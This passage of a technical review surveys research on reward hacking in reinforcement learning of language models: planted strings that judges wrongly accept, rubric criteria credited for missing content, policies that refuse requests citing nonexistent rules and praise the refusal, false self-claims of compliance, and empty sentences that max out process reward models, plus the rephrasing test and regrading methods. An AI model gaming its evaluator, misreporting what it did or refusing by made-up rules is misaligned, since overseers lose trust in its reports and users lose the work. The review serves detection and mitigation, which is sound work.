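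More accurate judges were not safer, and using accuracy to predict which judges policies would exploit was worse than guessing. One judge was 97.9 percent accurate on the policy's ordinary answers but accepted the brace on 63 percent of problems. The model its developers built it from was 93.3 percent accurate and accepted the brace on 13 percent. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one of three.

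The 12 runs are not independent, because all the runs with planted strings started from one of three fine-tuned policies. A further test used new starting policies with only two planted patterns, one more frequent and the other more acceptable to the judge. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would win in all six runs, including two in which the less frequent pattern won.

Each pattern that took hold in the main runs had first collected between 234 and 804 rewards. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, and at that initial rate a 300-step run would supply about 580 rewards. The exposure threshold therefore probably depends on run length, and rarer patterns might take hold in a longer run.

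#### Hard problems and blocked patterns

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved only once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred in the 12 runs on easier problems. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of answers to easy ones. Because acceptance was rarer in a group of hard-problem answers, an accepted string earned about 2.6 times as much normalised reward there. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

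Exposure before training predicts only the first exploit. Once one string makes up most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches that string's rate. From then on, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common. In several runs, such a pattern later replaced the first exploit.

Blocking a known exploit may not help for long. In four extra runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that had originally dominated. Another pattern replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

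### From planted strings to fluent wording

These runs don't test paraphrase, because a policy that outputs a brace is no longer answering the question. The same arithmetic should apply to fluent wording, with different numbers. A policy already uses many styles without any planting. If one in ten of its answers is formal, a step of 256 answers contains about 26 formal ones.

The false-acceptance rate has no direct equivalent when the reworded answer is correct, since accepting it is not a mistake. A tester could instead multiply how often a phrasing appears by the average number of points it adds relative to other answers to the same question. Lyu and colleagues did not test such a measure. Their finding that one pattern tends to displace the others may also not apply to correct answers, because one answer can be formal, confident and neatly laid out at the same time.

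Models can learn to reword text to change its score. *D-Judge* (2026) describes training a rewriter to change the harmfulness score a judge gives a response while keeping the response's meaning. That rewriter had no other task, whereas a policy has to discover wordings that raise its score while also learning to answer.

In a setup closer to this situation, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen3 4B on instruction-following and medical tasks, and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. It recorded the step at which the policy began to exploit the bonus. The odds ratio in the table compares how often good and poor answers had the feature during the first 60 steps. It is below 1 when the feature was less common in good answers.

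| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings and good wishes | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Particular layout | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The policy learned early in both tasks to use the words that earned a bonus. The researchers attribute this to training reinforcing whatever appears in good answers. A feature common in those answers would therefore spread before the policy has learned much from the bonus itself. Six runs are too few to establish this, but it fits the way GRPO credits every token in a high-scoring answer.

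Two other settings, a layout bonus on the medical task and a blessing bonus on the instruction task, produced no exploitation. The researchers suspect this is because the policy rarely wrote those features. Some features are also harder to produce on purpose. When asked directly, the model included the particular words every time but produced the layout in only 66 percent of attempts, and it increased its use of the layout much more slowly during training.

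Policies that learned to use rewarded words scored lower than those trained without a bonus. On IFBench, a test of instruction-following, the policy scored 31.7 percent before training, 33.3 percent after training without a bonus, 27.3 percent with a bonus for particular words, and 23.7 percent with a bonus for self-praise. On the medical benchmark, the policy that learned the favoured words still improved, from 42.8 to 44.4 percent, but training without a bonus brought it to 47.4 percent.

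These runs are the most direct evidence that a policy can learn to earn reward from its choice of words. They don't show how often this happens with an ordinary evaluator, because the researchers created the preference. The bonus was also large relative to the score of 0.5 above which they counted a success.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons through an answer before scoring it might be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, compared such judges with ones that score immediately. The gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores, then used these models as judges to train three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

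Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges came to earn the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from the gold evaluator eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak gold score, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

Policies trained with reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when the researchers read about 100 outputs of the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to consistently refuse the user's request, cite a rule that did not exist, and praise the refusal in text presented as a separate assessment.

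The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the creative-writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs 89.6 percent of the time when comparing them with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. That score was higher than Gemini 2.5's (85.2 percent) and slightly lower than that of OpenAI's o3 (92.4 percent). Policies based on two other models scored lower.

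The learned output leaves out what the user asked for, so it is not a paraphrase of a good answer. In one example, the user wanted an essay of at least 350 words on personal habits, and the policy wrote a refusal, which no rewording of such an essay would produce. Testing the judge on paraphrased essays would not have revealed this weakness, because a judge could score every version of a good essay identically and still reward the refusal.

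Agreement with the gold evaluator on ordinary responses did not predict how training would turn out. The table gives that agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Agreement with gold evaluator | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, not taught the gold evaluator's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
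| 4B, reasoning, taught the gold evaluator's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, taught the gold evaluator's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement of the five, yet its policies earned high gold scores. A plausible explanation is that judges trained to imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning also picked up its flaws, so a policy that learned to fool the judge also fooled the gold evaluator. In that case, the policies in the other rows look worse partly because their tricks worked only on the judge they were trained against. A gold evaluator can reveal reward hacking only if it doesn't share the flaw that the policy exploits.

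The researchers had already added rules against such outputs to the judge's prompt after seeing similar ones in early experiments. They then revised the prompt to target this pattern specifically, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

Judges that compared two responses had a similar weakness. A Llama policy trained with such a judge won 90.8 percent of creative-writing comparisons and scored 86.2 percent on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, about the same as o3. Its outputs restated the user's request with extra requirements that the outputs met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these additions as part of the user's request.

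### Training on rubrics

A rubric's specific criteria should leave less room for the judge's general taste in style, but they also give the policy many separate checks to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. The table gives the share, by rubric weight, that all three rejected.

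| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, all three models rejected as wrong most of what the policy had apparently just learned. These figures are conservative because they count only unanimous rejections, although the three models may share some errors with the training judges.

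The researchers used GPT-5.4 to sort 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36.0 percent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6 percent, the judge credited something the answer had left unstated. In the remaining 29.4 percent, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

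Most of these errors involve missing content, though vague wording can help hide the gap. For example, if a criterion asks for a lower dose in older patients, an answer that advises "care with older patients" does not meet it, but a lenient judge might infer the lower dose. A faithful paraphrase would be just as vague, so it would probably get the same undeserved credit.

#### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

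A policy can also exploit the rubric itself. On the medical questions, three frontier models judging with the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

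Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for including particular content. Such criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria that checked correctness or penalised unwanted material carried 8.6 percent. As training went on, answers grew longer and contained more false claims. The evidence linking these changes to the rubrics is correlational, since the researchers did not retrain the policy with a rebalanced rubric.

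Adding up scores across criteria makes reward hacking easier because, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, credit for easy criteria can offset failure on an important one. Suppose a medical rubric gives 4 points for the right diagnosis and 1 point each for six easy items, such as a clear layout or a reminder to see a doctor. An answer with the wrong diagnosis and all six easy items earns 6 of 10 points, while one with the right diagnosis and only one easy item earns 5.

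Some easy criteria concern only presentation, and developers often reuse them across questions. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives "well-organized" as an example. One template can satisfy such a criterion on every question, so training reinforces that template each time. The team trained Qwen3 8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold evaluator on a separate set of medical questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent.

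On science questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Every late science answer ran to the length limit, so part of the fall may come from answers being cut off. The policy used headings in place of content, which goes well beyond a change of style or rewording.

Policies can also learn to endorse their own answers. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counts such statements in 541 answers to instruction-following prompts. Before training, 10 answers ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 1 claimed to have followed the instructions. After GRPO training with one rubric-based reward, 133 ended this way and 56 made the claim, yet the same policy broke 63 percent of the instructions about capital letters. Policies trained with the other rewards in the study ended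 only 15 to 23 answers this way, so the effect depends heavily on the evaluator.

### Rewording, claims of quality and evasion

These behaviours all raise the score without a matching improvement in the answer, but they need different tests.

| What the policy does | How a tester can recognise it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the answer | A faithful paraphrase removes the gain | Goblin metaphors; words that earned a planted bonus |
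| Adds claims of quality | Deleting the claims removes the gain and leaves the answer intact | Self-praise; false statements of compliance |
| Evades all or part of the task | Checking the answer against the question reveals missing or false content | Empty strings; praised refusals; half-met criteria |

One output can fit more than one of these categories. The refusals in the reasoning-judge study evaded the task and contained self-praise. Good wishes at the end of a medical answer fall between categories, since they add a sentence but no medical content.

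Evasion has the most evidence. It accounts for the planted strings, the refusals and most of the wrongly credited rubric criteria. The policies in the process-reward-model training described earlier also did more than reword correct answers, since their accuracy was below 4 percent. Claims of quality have the second most evidence. One clear case arose without planting, and such claims also contributed to the refusals. The evidence for pure rewording is mainly vocabulary habits and preferences that researchers planted.

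Wang and colleagues rank long-windedness and flattery among the most commonly exploited surface traits. Both usually change what an answer says, so the ranking doesn't show that pure rewording is common.

Researchers may also be missing cases of rewording. Most of these studies detect reward hacking by checking whether the training score rises while a gold score falls. Evasion lowers the gold score because it makes the answers worse, but rewording leaves the content unchanged, so the gold score may stay level, or even rise if the gold evaluator also scores that style higher. OpenAI's goblins did not show up as a drop in any evaluation. Users complained that the model had become oddly familiar, and a researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for the investigation to include them.

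## Separating gains in wording from gains in content

When a policy's reward rises in training, the rephrasing test estimates how much of the rise comes from wording. Another model rewords the trained policy's answers without changing their meaning, and the evaluator scores the reworded versions.

Let R(T) be the average reward of the trained policy's answers and R(B) that of the base policy, which is the policy before training. R′ is the average after rewording. In its simplest form, the test gives

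wording share = [ R(T) − R′(T) ] / [ R(T) − R(B) ]

Tiwari and colleagues ran this test in *Reward Under Attack*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 1.5B on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. When Skywork's 1.5B model supplied the reward, it rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 on these problems. They then reworded the trained model's answers to the 2025 problems, which it had not trained on.

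| Answers to the 2025 problems | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43 percent) of that gain. The paper attributes the removed part to style and calls the remaining 0.226 the content component.

### How the reward models did before training

The drop of 0.169 is surprising because rewording had barely changed the rewards from similar models in an earlier test. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o alter solutions from ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first error. Some alterations kept the meaning and others made the solution wrong or irrelevant. The table gives the average change in reward, with the standard deviation in brackets.

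| Alteration | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Made wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Made more concise | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Paired with another question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
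| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

The figures for mismatched questions are hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which says that Skywork reliably penalises them and Qwen largely misses them. The rephrasing results are consistent throughout.

Both models would probably have passed an audit that used only these static tests, Qwen's more easily than Skywork's. If the shifts are roughly normal, changing the question's numbers lowered Qwen's reward by about 34 times its average absolute shift under rephrasing, and Skywork's by about 10 times. In a 2025 workshop version of the work, which had only the static tests, Tiwari and colleagues concluded that process reward models were generally robust to rephrasing, although the models often missed errors in logic.

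The two results can both be right, because training moved the policy towards wordings that the reward model scored unusually highly, and rewording then made them more ordinary again. The size of the drop therefore depends on how far the policy had moved, which tests on ordinary text cannot measure.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for text that raises the score. They used the reward models' gradients to choose up to 100 tokens to insert into eight flawed solutions, then tried the same tokens on eight new ones.

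| Reward model | New solutions, unaltered | With 100 chosen tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The tokens that worked on Skywork 1.5B were typically connectives such as "Therefore" and formatting marks. The test shows that the small Skywork model is much easier to exploit than the large one, but it doesn't test paraphrasing because the tokens add text to the solution. Qwen's apparent resistance is less certain. On the eight solutions used for the search, its reward fell from 0.658 with no tokens to 0.437 with 100 chosen ones, so the search may have failed.

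### The missing control

The 43 percent figure holds only if rewording would have left the base policy's reward unchanged. Tiwari and colleagues don't report a score for reworded base answers, so some of the 0.169 could be reward that any text would lose when GPT-4o rewrites it.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how unrequested edits can distort a comparison between a text and its rewrite. The researchers planted spelling mistakes in film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only how each review began. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, which could be mistaken for an effect of the first letter. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the first letter has no effect, because both have corrected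 spelling.

The same idea applies to the rephrasing test. Rewording both policies' answers and subtracting the base policy's loss gives

wording gain = [ R(T) − R′(T) ] − [ R(B) − R′(B) ]

wording share = wording gain / [ R(T) − R(B) ]

The static test gives a first guess at the missing number. If the base policy's answers also lost 0.02, the wording gain would be 0.149 and its share about 38 percent. But the 0.02 comes from Skywork's 7B model, and this policy trained against the 1.5B model, which may be more sensitive to wording. The answers also differ, since ProcessBench solutions come from many models, while the base policy here is a small model attempting problems far too hard for it. The table shows how the share depends on the assumed loss.

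| Assumed effect of rewording on the base policy | Wording gain | Wording share |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.05 | 0.219 | 55% |
| No change | 0.169 | 43% |
| Falls by 0.02 | 0.149 | 38% |
| Falls by 0.065 (26%, as the trained policy's did) | 0.104 | 26% |
| Falls by 0.169 | 0 | 0% |

Rewording could raise the base answers' reward, because GPT-4o may tidy up a small model's clumsy prose. For there to be no wording gain, the reworded base answers would have to score only 0.077, less than a third of their original reward. Some wording gain is therefore likely, but it could easily be anywhere from a quarter to a half of the total gain. Rewording the base policy's answers and scoring them would have taken little effort and would have measured the wording gain directly.

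The correction works only if the paraphraser affects both policies' answers in the same way. If GPT-4o repairs more of the base policy's prose than of the trained policy's, subtracting one loss from the other leaves some of the error. Reber and colleagues similarly assume that a rewrite's side effects do not depend on its direction, and also that their effect on the reward is additive.

The paraphraser's own style is another source of error. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared how language models changed personal narratives when told to improve them and when told only to rewrite them. Each of its 13 style markers moved in the same direction, and by almost the same amount, under both instructions. If the evaluator also favours the style that rewriting imposes, some of the wording gain will remain after paraphrasing. Using two paraphrasers with noticeably different styles would give a range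 instead of a single figure.

A paraphrase that changes the meaning can bias the result in either direction, so the test needs the equivalence checks described earlier. These checks are especially important for flawed solutions, because a faithful paraphrase has to keep the flaw, but a capable model may correct it without being asked or turn a muddled step into a clearly wrong one.

Finally, the AIME has only 30 problems a year. If the drop in reward varied between problems with a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95 percent interval for an average drop of 0.169 would run from about 0.06 to 0.28.

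### Reward that survives rewording

The 57 percent of the gain that survived rewording is not evidence of better reasoning, because the policy's accuracy on the training problems never rose above 3 to 4 percent. Skywork's reward is supposed to estimate a solution's chance of success, so an average of 0.472 after rewording would imply that nearly half the answers were on course to be right.

Most of the extra reward must therefore have come from something other than phrasing. Tiwari and colleagues describe the trained policy's answers as elaborate but flawed. A paraphrase keeps the number of steps, the equations and the overall plan of a solution, and a reward model can over-score all of these. The test can show that a gain doesn't depend on particular words, but showing that the gain was deserved requires checking whether the answers are correct.

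The second training run, against Qwen's 7B process reward model, shows the limits of the test more clearly. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Qwen's model checks for the first wrong step, and this sentence has no wrong step because it makes no mathematical claim.

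This isn't a wording effect, because "Let's take this one step at a time" is just as empty and would presumably score about as well. The rephrasing test would therefore give a wording share near zero for a policy that had stopped answering. The reward model whose scores changed least under rephrasing had also resisted the token search, yet the policy exploited it more completely than the others.

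Other process reward models have failed in ways that rewording would not reveal. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy attempted the given problem and then appended a different problem that it had already solved, and the reward model gave the whole response a perfect score. With two of the reward models, training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on standard mathematics tests dropped to nearly zero.

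Good performance in selecting solutions doesn't rule out such a collapse either. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared two reward models built from the same language model and the same solutions, one with human correctness labels (supervised) and one without (unsupervised). When they picked the best of eight solutions, average accuracy was 60.0 percent with the supervised model and 60.1 percent with the unsupervised one. But a 7B mathematics policy collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations when trained on the supervised model's rewards, while the same policy finished training on the unsupervised model's rewards with no sign of reward hacking.

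### Checking against a gold evaluator

Where problems have known answers, accuracy is the best gold measure. For open-ended tasks, developers need a stronger evaluator or an outside benchmark. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) used benchmarks for counselling and creative writing, and found that benchmark scores began to fall while the reward model's scores kept rising.

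Yang and colleagues had both the training judge and a gold judge grade the same held-out answers every 20 steps. The gold judge cost 20 times as much per token, which made it affordable for periodic checks but not for training. They compared how the two judges' scores changed over time and did not interpret the size of the gap between them. If the gold judge is always five points too harsh, that creates a gap, but it can't explain why the gold judge's scores fall while the training judge's rise. This argument fails if the gold judge's errors change as the policy changes, so they also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited.

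A gold evaluator can share the training judge's flaw. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes the reasoning-judge study as a case in which the hacking moved to the gold judge. A panel of judges from different model families reduces this risk. Mahmoud and colleagues used such a panel and also tested their medical policies on HealthBench. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

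The same researchers devised a check that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then measure how likely it would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

gap = average over tokens of [ log π(a | x) − log π(a | x, rubric) ]

Here π is the policy's probability for each token of the answer a to the question x. The gap is negative at first and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Across four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. The gap can't be used to detect a bad rubric, because the policy may be learning to satisfy bad criteria.

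Averages can hide reward hacking on individual questions. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared successive checkpoints of small GPT-2-scale policies and counted a question as hacked when its reward rose and an outside judge's score fell. In 3 of 12 settings, this pattern appeared on individual questions but not in the averages.

The idea is sensible, but noise can produce the same pattern. In the setting with the most hacking, reward and judge score both rose in 26 cases and both fell in 27, while reward alone rose in 37 and judge score alone rose in 30. If the two moved independently at random, each count would be about 30. A tester who looks at single questions should score each answer several times and ignore changes smaller than the noise.

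### Regrading with quoted evidence

When a rubric criterion requires particular content, researchers can make the judge point to it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *OPD Before RL* on policies trained on science questions with a Qwen3 32B judge. Before that training, one policy had copied whole answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. Another had written its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token.

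After 600 steps, the first policy often generated claims that it had met the criteria in place of the required content. When prompted for a physics derivation, it produced text saying that it had presented one, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it satisfied the rubric. The judge gave this answer full marks. The second policy's answer to the same question contained formulas and scored 0.648.

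Wang and colleagues regraded the answers in three steps:

1. A keyword search flagged answers that mentioned the rubric or vouched for their own quality.
2. The same judge graded the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met.
3. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.

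The last row of the table is a separate run in which the larger model had no instruction to maximise the score.

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied whole answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Matched next-token probabilities | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| Copied answers written without the instruction | 42.6% | 0.677 | 0.362 |

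In the first run, the judge's second reading lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. The model could evidently detect most of the missing content once instructed to look for it. Only flagged answers' scores could change, and they fell by about 0.57 on average.

The second policy's stable score is weaker evidence than it looks, because 98 percent of its answers kept their original grades. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini apply evidence-based grading to every answer in a fixed evaluation set. The two kinds of training scored much closer together on that set, with 0.682 and 0.735 for a 3B policy and 0.815 and 0.829 for a 7B policy. These scores don't overturn the first result, since the judge and the answers were different, but the smaller gap is a reason for testers to regrade a random sample as well as the answers a filter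 selects.

In the third run, the policy wrote outlines of answers, which a search for boasts would have missed. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the effect on performance. The judge gave this answer 30 out of 30. To detect these outlines, the researchers had to write a new rule that flagged answers with at least five bullet points beginning with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide".

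Rewording would not have exposed either habit, since a faithful paraphrase of an outline is still an outline. Evidence-based regrading, by contrast, misses gains from wording. When an answer supplies the content in a favoured style, the grader can find text to quote, so the answer keeps the points it gained from its wording. False content can also pass regrading, because the instructions told GPT-4o mini not to treat ordinary mistakes or hallucinations as reward hacking.

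### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, partly because they catch failures that would make the rephrasing test meaningless.

1. Before training, set aside questions that the policy will not train on. Score the base policy's answers to them in their original and reworded forms, with both the training evaluator and the gold evaluator.
2. At every checkpoint, read about 20 answers and track their length. Also track how often every answer in a GRPO group gets full marks. In Wang and colleagues' first run this happened in 41 percent of groups by step 600, so the rubric could no longer tell those answers apart.
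3. Every 20 to 25 steps, score new answers to the reserved questions with the gold evaluator, or check them against known answers.
4. If reward is rising faster than the gold score, regrade a random sample with quoted evidence.
5. Reword the trained policy's answers and calculate the corrected wording share. Do this at intervals even if the gold score is rising, because both evaluators may favour the same style.

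In step 5, the gold evaluator should also score the reworded answers. If its scores also fall more than they did for the base policy, either it shares the preference for that style or the paraphraser has damaged the content, and people need to compare the original and reworded answers to find out which.

The table assumes that the training reward has risen and that the answers are not empty. "Little" means no more than the noise between repeated scores.

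| Gold score | Reward lost to rewording, after correction | Reward lost when the judge must quote evidence | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Little | Little | The answers have improved |
| Rises | Much | Little | Better content along with a wording gain, or a style that both evaluators favour |
| Level | Much | Little | A wording gain with the content unchanged |
| Level or falling | Little | Much | Claims or outlines in place of content |
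| Level or falling | Little | Little | False or unwanted content that the evaluator or its rubric rewards |

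## Making evaluators less sensitive to wording

A developer who finds that rewording an answer raises its score can retrain the evaluator, correct its scores, or select answers by a rule that penalizes unusual ones. Any of these can make scores more stable without making them more accurate, so a tester should compare accuracy before and after the change, on both original and reworded text.

### Penalising score differences between paraphrases

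Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, a set of open-ended conversations with a quality score for each response. They had Llama 3 70B paraphrase every response, then minimised a loss with two parts:

loss = ( r(x, a) − s )² + α ( r(x, a) − r(x, a′) )²

Here, s is the score in the data, a′ is the paraphrase, and α (10 in the main experiments) sets the strength of the penalty. The first part is the usual regression loss. The second part is zero only when both wordings get the same score.

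For comparison, they trained another model with the paraphrases as extra data, giving each paraphrase the same target score as its original:

loss = ( r(x, a) − s )² + ( r(x, a′) − s )²

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target score is 3.0.

| Score for the original | Score for the paraphrase | Loss with the penalty | Loss with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.04 + 3.60 = 3.64 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 |
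| 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.16 + 0 = 0.16 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |

The penalty strongly favours the second row, where the scores match but the original's score is further from the target. The extra-data loss favours the first row. This loss equals twice the squared error of the average score plus half the squared difference between the two scores, so it also discourages differences. But it gives the difference only a quarter of the weight of the error, whereas the penalty gives it ten times the weight.

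The next table gives accuracy on reWordBench's four subsets. "Altered" covers all the transformations, most of which are not paraphrases. The last two columns give the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Subset | Training | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Total drop | Drop under paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Chat | Extra data | 93.0 | 80.8 | 12.2 | 3.1 |
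| Chat | Penalty | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Chat Hard | Extra data | 67.5 | 54.6 | 12.9 | 6.8 |
| Chat Hard | Penalty | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Safety | Extra data | 79.8 | 72.6 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Safety | Penalty | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | Extra data | 85.2 | 67.0 | 18.2 | 4.9 |
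| Reasoning | Penalty | 84.9 | 69.1 | 15.8 | 5.5 |

The penalty roughly halved the total drop on Chat and Chat Hard, but part of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on unaltered text. On Chat Hard, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on altered text and fell by 4.2 on the originals, so the fall on the originals accounts for more than half of the reduction in the drop. On Safety, the penalised model was less accurate on both altered and original text. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples.

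The penalty did not consistently help with paraphrase, the one change it targets. The accuracy drop under paraphrase shrank on Chat and Safety, barely changed on Chat Hard and grew on Reasoning. Subtracting that drop from the original accuracy gives about 64 percent on paraphrased Chat Hard items for the standard model and 60 percent for the penalised one, so the standard model would be the better choice for such text. The Reasoning figure is hard to interpret because that subset consists of mathematics and code, which the paper's list of transformations excludes from paraphrasing.

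Most of the benefit appeared on changes the model had not trained on. One of these inserts the better response into the prompt and tells the model to ignore it, and resistance to this change grew as α increased. The penalty may therefore reduce reliance on surface features in general. Wu and colleagues also argue that accuracy on the original benchmark overstates a model's quality, because models can overfit to the benchmark's quirks. If so, some of the lost accuracy does not reflect lower quality. That argument is weaker here than for leading public models, because all three models were trained on HelpSteer2 and the researchers did not select them for their benchmark scores.

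#### Results when the model selects answers

Wu and colleagues also used the standard and penalised models to select the best of 64 responses, and separately fine-tuned a language model on responses selected this way. In both settings, a judge preferred the outputs obtained with the penalised model, choosing them in up to 59 percent of comparisons.

The comparison was repeated on pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, to check that length did not explain the result. The penalised model's outputs won 58 and 57 percent of best-of-64 comparisons on two sets of prompts, and 52 percent after fine-tuning. Each sample had only 100 to 250 pairs, so the margin of error is at least six points. The best-of-64 results are therefore borderline, and the fine-tuning result is consistent with no difference.

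The judge was Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases for training and testing. The penalty trained the reward model to score Llama's phrasing the same as the original. If the standard model had undervalued Llama's style and the judge favors that style, removing the bias could improve the results even if the answers were no better. Human judges, or a judge from another model family, would be a better test. Using a different paraphraser would also show whether the 1.4-point drop on Chat holds for rewordings unlike Llama's.

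These experiments cover random paraphrases and selection, but not reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on selected responses gives a policy little chance to find and exploit the reward model's remaining weaknesses over many updates. The method requires one paraphrase per training response and a second pass through the model for each example, but scoring takes no extra compute.

### Consistency training for safety classifiers

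The researchers behind *Guarding the Meaning* trained safety classifiers for consistency without using human labels. For each set of paraphrases, they chose one target and trained the classifier to move all its scores towards it:

loss = (1/n) Σ | pᵢ − p̂ |

Here pᵢ is the classifier's probability that paraphrase i is safe, and p̂ is the target. Because the target comes from the classifier's own scores, training can make the classifier consistently wrong. The choice of target determines which kind of mistake becomes more common.

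Suppose a classifier gives five paraphrases scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, where 0.5 or more means safe. The mean is 0.52, so training towards it would teach the classifier to call all five safe, although it had called three of them unsafe. The researchers instead convert the scores to log-odds and measure how lopsided they are, using the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃:

skew = ( Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂ ) / ( Q₃ − Q₁ )

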